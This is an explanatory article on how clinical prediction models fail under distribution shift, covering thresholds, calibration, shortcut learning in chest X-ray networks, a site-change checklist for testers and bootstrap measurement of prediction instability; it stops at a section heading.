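# Robustness of clinical AI under distribution shift: how medical models fail, how to stress-test them, and what regulators ask for

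## Clinical prediction models, decision thresholds and distribution shift

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or that some event, such as death in hospital, will follow. QRISK does this for cardiovascular disease and PREDICT for survival after breast cancer, while ARDA analyses photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. Models range from regression equations with a handful of inputs to neural networks that process whole images. Developers fit a model to the records of past patients, and clinicians then use it on new ones, often in other hospitals and years later. Any difference between those two sets of data is a distribution shift. Robustness researchers study how reliable a model's decisions remain under such shifts, under smaller disturbances such as a noisy measurement, and under deliberate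 tampering with the inputs.

### From a patient to a decision

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists its nine inputs: the patient's age, the level of the blood marker CA125, six features an examiner reads off an ultrasound scan (including the tumour's diameter and its proportion of solid tissue), and whether the patient came to a specialist oncology centre.

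A hypothetical 48-year-old woman has a seven-centimetre tumour, found at her local hospital. The examiner enters the nine values that ADNEX, a form of logistic regression, uses to estimate the probability of a benign tumour and of each of four malignant types. The four malignant probabilities add up to her risk score, say 12%. Experts often recommend an operating threshold of 10%, so the hospital refers her to an oncology centre. If her score had been 8%, she would have stayed at the local hospital.

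Clinicians act when f(x) ≥ t, where x stands for the inputs, f(x) for the risk score and t for the operating threshold. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) = t. With one input the boundary is typically a point on a line, with two it is a curve, and with nine it is a surface in nine-dimensional space. Two women with scores of 9.9% and 10.1% have almost the same predicted risk, yet the rule sends them to different hospitals. The score alone also doesn't show how far a patient's inputs are from the boundary, that is, how much her CA125 or the measured diameter would have to change to flip the decision.

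### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold expresses a judgement about two kinds of error, the missed case and the false alarm. Suppose a patient's true risk is p, and write C for the cost of each outcome: C_TP for a true positive (a sick patient who gets the intervention), C_FP for a false positive, C_FN for a false negative and C_TN for a true negative. Intervening has an expected cost of p·C_TP + (1 − p)·C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p·C_FN + (1 − p)·C_TN. The threshold is the risk at which the two are equal, and solving for it gives

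t = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

Wynants and colleagues work this through for ADNEX, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. They estimate 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer found and treated, 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour, and 0% for a benign tumour left alone. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + (95 − 15)), or about 6%. The more common threshold of 10% corresponds to accepting up to nine needless operations for each cancer found. Clinicians disagree about how many are acceptable. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in discussions across several countries, they arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%.

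Many developers skip this reasoning and use software to pick the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients in their dataset. This assumes that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad. In the ADNEX data of Wynants and colleagues, this method gives a threshold of 31%, at which the model detects 88% of cancers. Lowering the threshold to 6% raises detection to 98% but produces many more false alarms. The "best" threshold could also change with a different sample of patients.

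The cost formula holds only if a score of 6% means a 6% risk. If a model's scores are half the true risk, clinicians who act at a score of 6% are waiting until the true risk reaches 12%.

### Measuring performance

Van Calster and colleagues measured how ADNEX performed in practice using records of 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of them malignant. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones.

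Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A clinician who sees an alert needs the positive predictive value, because she knows the model has flagged the patient but does not yet know the diagnosis.

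All three figures change with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in this group.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 women with a score of 30%, for example, about 30 should have cancer. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the women had 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted risks. The AUC does not detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold and every cancer would be missed.

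### Three kinds of shift

Let y be the outcome, 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of patients. P(y|x) is the risk among patients with inputs x, which f(x) estimates. P(y) is the prevalence, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs among sick patients and among healthy patients.

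In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic in both groups. A model that had learned P(y|x) correctly at every age would remain correct. Errors arise where the development data included few young patients and the model had to extrapolate.

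In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. During an outbreak, for example, many more people have the disease, but patients with the disease present as they did before.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), and the strictest definitions also require P(x) to stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2016 redefinition of sepsis, which replaced signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction as the criterion. A patient with the same pulse, temperature and blood values could have counted as septic under the old definition but not the new one.

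These definitions overlap at one point that often causes confusion. Bayes' rule makes the odds of disease for a given patient equal to the likelihood ratio of her inputs multiplied by the odds of disease in the population:

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] · [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the last factor falls from 0.111 to 0.020, and every patient's odds fall to about 18% of their previous value. A patient whose risk was 50% now has a risk of about 16%. So a prevalence shift changes P(y|x) as well. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows in a table that P(x|y) stays the same under prevalence shift but changes under concept shift. Concept shift is therefore a change in risk that the new prevalence cannot account for. The distinction matters because developers can correct scores for a new prevalence with a simple formula, but no such formula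 exists for concept shift in general.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses skin lesions to show that the kind of shift to expect depends on the causal direction between image and label. If the label y is a biopsy result, the cancer causes the lesion's appearance, and a clinic with more melanoma may see a simple prevalence shift. If y is a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, the photograph causes the label. In that case, the mix of photographs may change, which is a covariate shift, or the dermatologists may grade differently, which is a concept shift.

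New equipment does not fit neatly into this scheme. A different scanner changes P(x|y), because the same tumour now produces a different image. Even though the patients and the disease prevalence have not changed, the risk for a given image, P(y|x), usually has.

### Why real shifts are mixtures

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the decade, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Because the formula was fixed, the rise in predicted risk must have come from a change in the inputs, P(x). Patients were older, and more of them had had a recent heart attack. The fall in mortality is therefore hard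 to explain unless the risk for a given patient also fell, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed these changes.

Different kinds of shift tend to occur together for structural reasons. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* emphasises that when a disease becomes more common, one of its causes usually has too. If a new virus doubles the number of pneumonia patients, the additional patients have viral pneumonia, and their X-rays and blood counts may differ from those of earlier patients. If they do, P(y) and P(x|y) change together. Changes in recording habits can also cause more than one kind of shift. If a hospital used to order a certain blood test only for patients who looked ill and now orders it for everyone, the recorded values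 change, and so does the risk associated with having any result on file. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats such a change as both covariate shift and concept shift.

Butler and colleagues judge joint shifts to be "more common than not in healthcare". Direct measurements are scarcer. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that, in experiments on real data, reweighting cases to correct for covariate or prevalence shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. The samples were probably too small for the reweighting to work properly, which weakens this evidence. Still, finding that P(x) has changed gives no grounds for assuming that P(y|x) has not.

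### The same model where the disease is rarer

A shift in prevalence alone can change how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is applied at the same threshold to 1,000 patients in each of two places.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
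| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

Nearly half of the alerts are correct at the first site, but only one in seven is correct at the second. The model is the same at both sites, and so are its sensitivity, specificity and AUC, because these depend on P(x|y) and not on the proportion of patients who are sick. A validation report that listed only those three figures would therefore not show the difference.

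Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, tested ADNEX at the same 10% threshold on women whom UK hospitals were seeing for suspected cancer. In the main group 5.7% had ovarian cancer, against 49% of the 894 women described earlier. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 75%, which implies a positive predictive value somewhat under 20%, compared with 72% in the earlier group. Most of that drop follows from the lower prevalence, as in the table. The comparison is imperfect, however, because sensitivity and specificity also changed, so P(x|y) differed between the groups. The UK study also included only premenopausal women and counted only primary invasive ovarian cancer.

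Such changes are common and are known as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity dropped by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of additional prevalence. The difference in specificity between the two ADNEX studies is within that range, at about a quarter of a percentage point for each point of prevalence. The calculation with fixed sensitivity and specificity is therefore a first approximation, and only data from the new hospital can show how accurate it is.

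### Average accuracy, stable decisions and deliberate attack

"Robust" has no settled meaning in this field. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found eight separate concepts of robustness, covering problems from missing data to adversarial attacks. For someone testing a model, much of this can be reduced to three questions that people often treat as one.

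One question is whether the model is accurate on average in the population where clinicians will use it. Sensitivity, predictive value, AUC and calibration all measure this, and distribution shift can change their values.

A model's decisions may also be unstable for individual patients. The woman with a score of 12% might no longer be above the threshold if the examiner measured her tumour again, or if the developers had rebuilt the model from a different sample of the same population. The second possibility is called prediction instability, and averages can hide it completely, because two versions of a model may each miss 20 of 434 cancers, but not all in the same women.

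A model can also fail because someone deliberately attacks it. Unlike measurement error, an attacker searches for a change to an image or record that moves it across the decision boundary, and needs to find only one. A model that goes wrong on one altered image in ten thousand will pass almost any test with random noise, but it will still fail against an attacker who can find that image and submit it.

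## Why a model that works at one hospital fails at another

Most failures at a new hospital involve no attacker. The Epic sepsis model, an alert that many American hospitals run inside their records software, did much worse at an outside hospital than its developer had reported. The model's formula and threshold usually stay the same in such cases, but the patients, the machines that measure them, the way staff record the results or the treatment that follows may differ. A tester can examine these causes one at a time to see how each affects the decision boundary.

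### Where the data fix the boundary

Training adjusts a model until its scores fit the outcomes of the patients in the development data. Those patients determine the model's decision boundary only for patients similar to them. For other patients, the model extrapolates. It still produces a score, but that score depends mostly on the type of model the developers chose.

Suppose the development data cover ages 50 to 80, and the risk of some complication rises from 5% to 20% over that range. A logistic regression extends the same curve to younger ages and gives a 20-year-old a risk of about 1%. A decision tree, which sorts patients into groups by cut-offs, puts the 20-year-old in its youngest group, with a risk of at least 5%. At an operating threshold of 3%, the tree flags this patient and the regression doesn't. In this example of what researchers call underspecification, both models fit the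 development data, but the data include nobody young enough to show which prediction is more accurate.

Gaps in training data are easy to find for a variable like age but much harder to find for images. Suppose every X-ray of a diseased lung came from one scanner and every X-ray of a healthy lung came from another. The data would then contain no example of a diseased lung on the second scanner, so they couldn't determine where the model's decision boundary should fall for such images, even if the archive held 100,000 X-rays.

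### Patient mix

A pure covariate shift changes the mix of patients but not the correct decision boundary. More patients may then fall outside the range of the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. The resulting failure appears in a subgroup. For example, the model may be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for patients under 40. A change in the number of alerts does not prove that the model is failing, since a hospital with sicker patients should get more alerts.

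How a study recruits patients can cause a less obvious problem. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, give the example of a study that enrols older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy volunteers. Even in healthy people, memory scores and the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, vary with age. A model trained on brain scans and memory tests can therefore separate the two groups partly by age. At a clinic where patients with and without the disease are equally old, age no longer helps the model, so it makes more errors even though the disease and the scanner are the same. Because the scans and memory tests both reflect age, agreement between them does not show that the model has detected the disease. The shift is a mixture, since the inputs change among both the sick and the healthy.

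### Equipment and laboratory methods

A different machine can give different numbers for the same patient. Suppose a rule flags everyone whose blood marker exceeds 35 units, and the hospital buys an analyser that reads 10% higher. A reading of 35 on the new analyser corresponds to about 32 on the old one, so patients who would have read between 32 and 35 on the old machine now trigger alerts. As with a new scanner, P(x|y) and P(y|x) both change. The typical sign is a sudden change in the alert rate or the average reading on the day of the switch.

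Staff can rarely correct for a change of scanner by dividing by a single factor. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that classified how aggressive a prostate cancer was, using 5,478 MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol and tested it on another, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. That is a moderate loss, though it may be much larger for some pairs of scanners.

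### Coding and missing data

Hospitals also differ in what they record as disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The study's software labeled an X-ray from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two systems were stricter, so the same X-ray with the same report could count as pneumonia in one dataset but not in another. This is a concept shift caused entirely by labeling, because the correct boundary changes with the definition of pneumonia. The disagreements are probably concentrated in cases where the radiologist was unsure.

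Models can also fail because of how they handle missing values. Many systems fill in a missing blood result with the average. If one hospital measures lactate in nearly everyone and another in one patient in five, four-fifths of the second hospital's patients receive the same filled-in value. Their scores become more alike, and the score of a very ill patient who wasn't tested moves towards the average, perhaps below the threshold. If the hospitals also differ in whom they test, covariate shift and concept shift occur together. Units should be checked separately. A glucose of 5.5 mmol/l equals 99 mg/dl, so a model that expects one unit and receives the other will extrapolate far beyond its training data.

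### Clinical practice

Better care produces a concept shift, and is the likely reason EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths after heart surgery. The correct boundary moves towards sicker patients while the model's boundary stays where it was, so clinicians get alerts for people whose true risk is now below the threshold. The AUC may barely change. A model's own alerts can cause the same shift if they prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event.

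The standard historical example of such drift concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on the following nine years. The models included logistic regressions, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to Van Calster and colleagues, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk.

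Over those years the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If only prevalence had changed, every patient's odds would have fallen by about a fifth, and a patient with a score of 10% would have had a risk of about 8%. But the patients had also become older, more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, and their use of various medicines had risen. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found that all the models overpredicted risk as the event rate fell, and that differences between models appeared when the relations between inputs and outcome changed. These are correlations over a single decade in one hospital system, so they suggest causes but don't prove them.

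The overestimation grew over time for the regression models but remained small for the random forest and the neural network. Later studies don't support this as a general rule, so the choice of algorithm isn't a reliable protection against drift. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means high scores are too high and low scores too low. In 2026, *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reported a random forest for thyroid cancer with an AUC close to 0.90 at an outside hospital. Its calibration slope there was 0.304, and only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

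A model can still work at other hospitals. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, an October 2026 review, mentions a random forest with 20 inputs that performed moderately well at five other Chinese hospitals and improved after the researchers refitted it with local data.

### A shortcut in numbers

Changes in patients, machines and practice harm a model most when it relies on a shortcut. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sick, and any patient's X-ray may show a true sign of the disease, a site marker, such as a label that technicians on one ward stick on the film, or both. The marker appears on 90% of sick patients' X-rays and 10% of healthy patients' X-rays, because most of the sick patients are on that ward. The true sign appears on 75% of sick patients' X-rays and 25% of healthy patients' X-rays. Within each group, the marker and the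 sign occur independently.

At a second hospital, technicians put the marker on half of all X-rays, whatever the diagnosis. Bayes' rule gives the risk for each combination:

| Marker | True sign | Share of the sick, first hospital | Share of the healthy, first hospital | Risk, first hospital | Risk, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 67.5% | 2.5% | 96% | 75% |
| yes | no | 22.5% | 7.5% | 75% | 25% |
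| no | yes | 7.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 75% |
| no | no | 2.5% | 67.5% | 4% | 25% |

The fifth column shows the scores from the best possible model for the first hospital. With a threshold of 50%, it flags all and only the patients with the marker, and it is right 90% of the time. The true sign shifts the scores but never enough to change who is flagged. At the second hospital, the same model flags half of the sick and half of the healthy, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that used only the true sign would have been right 75% of the time at both hospitals.

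Nothing at the first hospital would have exposed the problem, because the marker does predict disease there. A larger sample or a fresh test set from the same wards would only confirm the 90%. The AUC falls less than the accuracy, from 0.945 to 0.625, because the true sign still affects how the model ranks patients with the same marker status. Changing the threshold does not repair the model, since even the best threshold gives only 62.5% accuracy at the second hospital.

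A link between marker and disease can also reverse. Zhu and colleagues work out a case in which a background factor is unrelated to the disease in the general population, but a study mostly enrols people in whom the two go together. A rule that uses only the background factor is wrong for 10% of that study's participants, but for 90% of participants in a study that mostly enrols people in whom the two don't go together. A rule based on the patient's physiology relative to the background factor is wrong in about 2.3% of cases in both studies, although it requires knowing exactly how the disease and the background factor affect the body.

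### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that neural networks use such links in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on images they had set aside. The table gives the AUCs.

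| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Most of the apparent gain behind the AUC of 0.931 came from comparing patients of different hospitals, rather than from more varied training data. Within the two hospitals, the same network reached only 0.733 and 0.805, hardly different from the networks trained on one hospital alone. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

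To exploit that difference, a network has to recognise the hospital. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided an image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

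In the most informative experiment, the researchers varied only the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who looked only at internal results would therefore have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

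Indiana contributed only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The network trained on both natural collections also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. The study is strong evidence that internal tests can exaggerate performance, but weaker evidence that pooling hospitals makes a model worse.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers did not notice that one manufacturer's images had inverted colours until they went through the images by hand.

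### COVID-19 and the missing combinations

During the pandemic, many groups trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and healthy X-rays from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model to find out what it had learned. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

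The first dataset used by DeGrave and colleagues combined 112,120 images without COVID-19, all from the NIH, with 408 COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The second dataset was meant to be fairer, with both groups from the region of Valencia in Spain, though from different collections and years. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The first networks lost about half of their advantage over chance and the second about 60%, so drawing both groups from one region had not helped.

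The researchers then created some of the combinations that the training data lacked. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to just under 50% for the image without the disease. For the COVID-19 image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features still supported the diagnosis. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. In another image, moving the shoulders to the upper corners multiplied the predicted odds several hundredfold, although the probability stayed below 1%. These tests used selected images, so they don't show what share of patients would get a different result.

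DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models had the same gap between internal and external results. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which suggests that the gap wasn't just due to a difference in labels.

Some shortcuts also work at another hospital, so an external test can miss them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more on images from the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, or if staff at both X-ray the sickest patients from the front, a model can use these facts and pass the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a clinically dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network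 may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would do well on archived images from any hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### Newer evidence and foundation models

Researchers have continued to find site-specific shortcuts, and not only in images. Zhu and colleagues cite studies across several intensive care databases in which models predicted deaths partly from features specific to one hospital, and internal tests overestimated how well the models would perform at others. Their method tries to separate evidence of disease from the effects of enrolment. In experiments transferring models between two American intensive care databases, it raised the AUC for predicting death by 0.036 in one direction and 0.035 in the other, compared with ordinary training. They call these experiments exploratory, and the gains are modest. In August 2026, *A Bio-Inspired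 Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* still described models' reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern for chest X-rays.

Foundation models can also fail at a new hospital. Developers first train them on very large collections of data, usually without diagnoses, and then fit them to a particular task with a smaller labelled set. If a marker and a disease go together in the labelled set, the second step can still exploit the link. DeGrave and colleagues tried a simpler model with this structure, fitting a logistic regression to the output of an unchanged network that had been trained on everyday photographs. The gap in performance between hospitals was no smaller.

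A good representation of patients does not by itself remove a shortcut. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues gave a model the true underlying variables, a better representation than any pre-training could deliver, and then reversed the pattern of enrolment. In two versions of the experiment, the AUC for recognising the disease fell to 0.043 and 0.265, worse than chance. Correcting for enrolment raised it to 0.883 and 0.825. Neither result comes from a current medical foundation model, and pre-training on millions of scans may well weaken some shortcuts, but a tester should assume that they remain until the particular model has passed a test for them.

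### When the hospital is legitimate context

One can object that a model is right to take the hospital into account. By Bayes' rule, a doctor should suspect pneumonia more readily where a third of chest X-rays show it than where one in a hundred do. In the worked example, a model without the marker would be 15 percentage points less accurate at the first hospital.

The results of Zech and colleagues partly test this objection. Training on both hospitals did not improve the ranking of patients within either one, and a ranking across hospitals is of little use to a clinician choosing among her own patients. This doesn't quite refute the objection, because a correct adjustment for prevalence doesn't change the order of patients within a hospital, or the AUC there. It would improve calibration, and therefore the decisions made at a fixed threshold. The networks trained on one hospital were badly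 calibrated at the other.

Other parts of the objection are weaker. The difference between pneumonia rates of 34% and 1% came partly from looser labels at Mount Sinai, so some of the "context" was an artefact of the dataset. An unfamiliar marker in Indiana carries no information about how common pneumonia is there. If the model infers from the scanner that a patient is on a ward, the clinician, who already knows this, may count it twice when she combines the model's score with her own judgement.

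A model can legitimately use site information if it reflects a real, current difference in risk that developers have measured at that hospital. Entering this information as an explicit disease prevalence, which staff can check and update, is safer than letting a network infer it from a metal token in an X-ray. To check how a model uses site information, a tester can compute the AUC and calibration separately for each hospital and department, then repeat the test at a hospital that contributed no training data.

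### A list of changes to fill in

The tester fills in the last column for each new site, and again after any major change at an existing one. The developer has to supply the facts about the development data. If nobody knows the answer, the tester should write "unknown" and treat the item as changed.

| What may differ | What to compare with the development data | Shift and effect on the boundary | How failure shows | Finding and date |
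|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, severity of illness | Range of each input; share of patients outside the old range | Covariate shift; the model extrapolates where it had no data | Poor calibration in a subgroup | |
| Route into the hospital or dataset | Referral and exclusion rules; age of sick and healthy patients separately | Mixed; background factors no longer go with disease as before | Errors vary with age or referral route | |
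| Frequency of the disease | Prevalence in each department | Prevalence shift; the correct boundary moves, the model's does not | Scores too high or too low throughout; different positive predictive value | |
| Scanner, analyser, software | Maker, protocol, version, units; the same samples on both machines | P(x\|y) changes; readings move across a fixed boundary | Step in the alert rate on the day of the switch | |
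| Definition of the outcome | Written definition; a sample of cases labelled under both rules | Concept shift; the correct boundary moves with the definition | Disagreement on borderline cases | |
| Missing tests | Share missing for each input; rule for filling gaps | Covariate and concept shift; patients move towards the filled-in value | Bunched scores; missed cases among untested patients | |
| Treatment and protocols | Dates of new guidelines, drugs and alerts | Concept shift; the correct boundary moves, the model's does not | Steady AUC with worsening calibration | |
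| Markers, text, tubes, positioning | How often each appears among sick and healthy patients | Shortcut; the boundary depends on the marker | High internal and low external AUC; swapping the marker changes the score | |
| Which ward uses which machine | Prevalence for each machine | Shortcut; the boundary depends on the machine | AUC within each ward well below the pooled AUC | |

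## Measuring how stable decisions are near the threshold

Training on a different sample of patients, or from a different random start, would have produced a slightly different model, which could change the decision for some patients even at the hospital where the original was built. Developers can measure this prediction instability by rebuilding the model many times and counting how often each patient's classification changes.

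### The bootstrap procedure

The bootstrap imitates the collection of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one sample that exists. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out seven steps:

1. Use the finished model to predict a risk for each of the N patients in the development dataset.
2. Draw N patients at random from that dataset, with replacement. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
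3. Build a new model from this resample, repeating everything the developers did the first time, including the selection of inputs and the tuning of settings.
4. Use the new model to predict a risk for each of the original N patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 rebuilt models.
6. Store each patient's original prediction together with the predictions from all the rebuilt models.
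7. Plot and summarise the differences.

The basic graph is a prediction instability plot, with each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the rebuilt models' predictions on the vertical axis. For a stable model, the points form a narrow band along the diagonal. Riley and Collins add two lines that enclose the middle 95% of the predictions. They prefer to call the range between these lines a "stability interval" rather than a "confidence interval", because the patient's true risk may lie outside it.

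Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If developers originally selected eight of 30 inputs but give every rebuilt model the same eight, they leave out the instability of the selection. Riley and Collins accept a compromise for choices that are hard to automate, such as a statistician's judgement about the shape of a curve. A hospital that buys a model usually has neither the development data nor the code, so it has to ask the developer for the results.

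If the model is very flexible, step 4 can exaggerate the instability that a new patient would face. Such a model can partly memorise the patients in its resample, so a patient's prediction may depend on whether the resample included her own record. Developers with enough data can avoid this by making the predictions for a separate group of patients.

### Two measures for each patient

Write p̂ᵢ for the original prediction for patient i, p̂_bi for the prediction from rebuilt model b, and B for the number of rebuilt models. The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) of patient i is

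MAPEᵢ = (1/B) · Σ_b |p̂_bi − p̂ᵢ|

The word "error" is a little misleading, since the formula compares the rebuilt models' predictions with the original model's, not with the patient's true risk.

The classification instability index is the proportion of rebuilt models that put a patient on the opposite side of the threshold from the original model. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the original model gives a patient a risk of 9%, so it doesn't flag her. Five rebuilt models give her 7%, 12%, 8%, 11% and 9%. These differ from the original by 2, 3, 1, 2 and 0 percentage points, so her MAPE is 1.6 points. Two of the five models flag her, so the index is 40%.

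Five models are far too few for a reliable figure. If developers rebuild the model 200 times and 70 of the rebuilt models place her above the threshold, the index is 35%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. This means there is roughly a one in three chance that a model built from another sample of the same size would have flagged her.

### Why patients near the threshold matter most

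A patient with a predicted risk of 9% is only one percentage point below a threshold of 10%. Suppose that each patient's predictions from the rebuilt models are normally distributed around the original prediction, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The patient at 9% would then be above the threshold in about 35% of rebuilt models, compared with about 3% for a patient at 5% and about 0.1% for a patient at 2%. Only the first patient's decision is seriously unstable, even though the predictions vary equally for all three.

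A wide stability interval does not change the decision if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* describes a model with a threshold of 8%. For a child with an original risk of 20%, the stability interval ran from 10% to 30%, so the child stayed in the high-risk group across the whole interval.

A simple approximation gives the total number of decisions at stake. Let g(t) be the density of scores at the threshold t. A density of 4 means that about 4% of all patients have scores within a band one percentage point wide there. If every score rises by a small amount d, the patients who cross the threshold are those whose scores were between t − d and t, so

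share of decisions that flip ≈ g(t) · d

A move of 0.02 changes the decision for about 8% of patients when the density is 4, but only 1% when the density is 0.5.

When a model is rebuilt, some patients' scores rise and others fall. The formula still works if d is the average absolute change among patients near the threshold, which is their average MAPE. If that average is two percentage points and the density is 4, a typical rebuilt model would reclassify about 8% of patients.

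A hospital can estimate the density from its own scores, without the development data. If 200 of its last 1,000 patients scored between 7.5% and 12.5%, the density is 0.20/0.05 = 4. The approximation becomes unreliable when d is large or when a model gives only a few distinct scores. For instance, a small decision tree may give 150 patients the same score, so they will all cross the threshold together.

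### The effect of sample size and method

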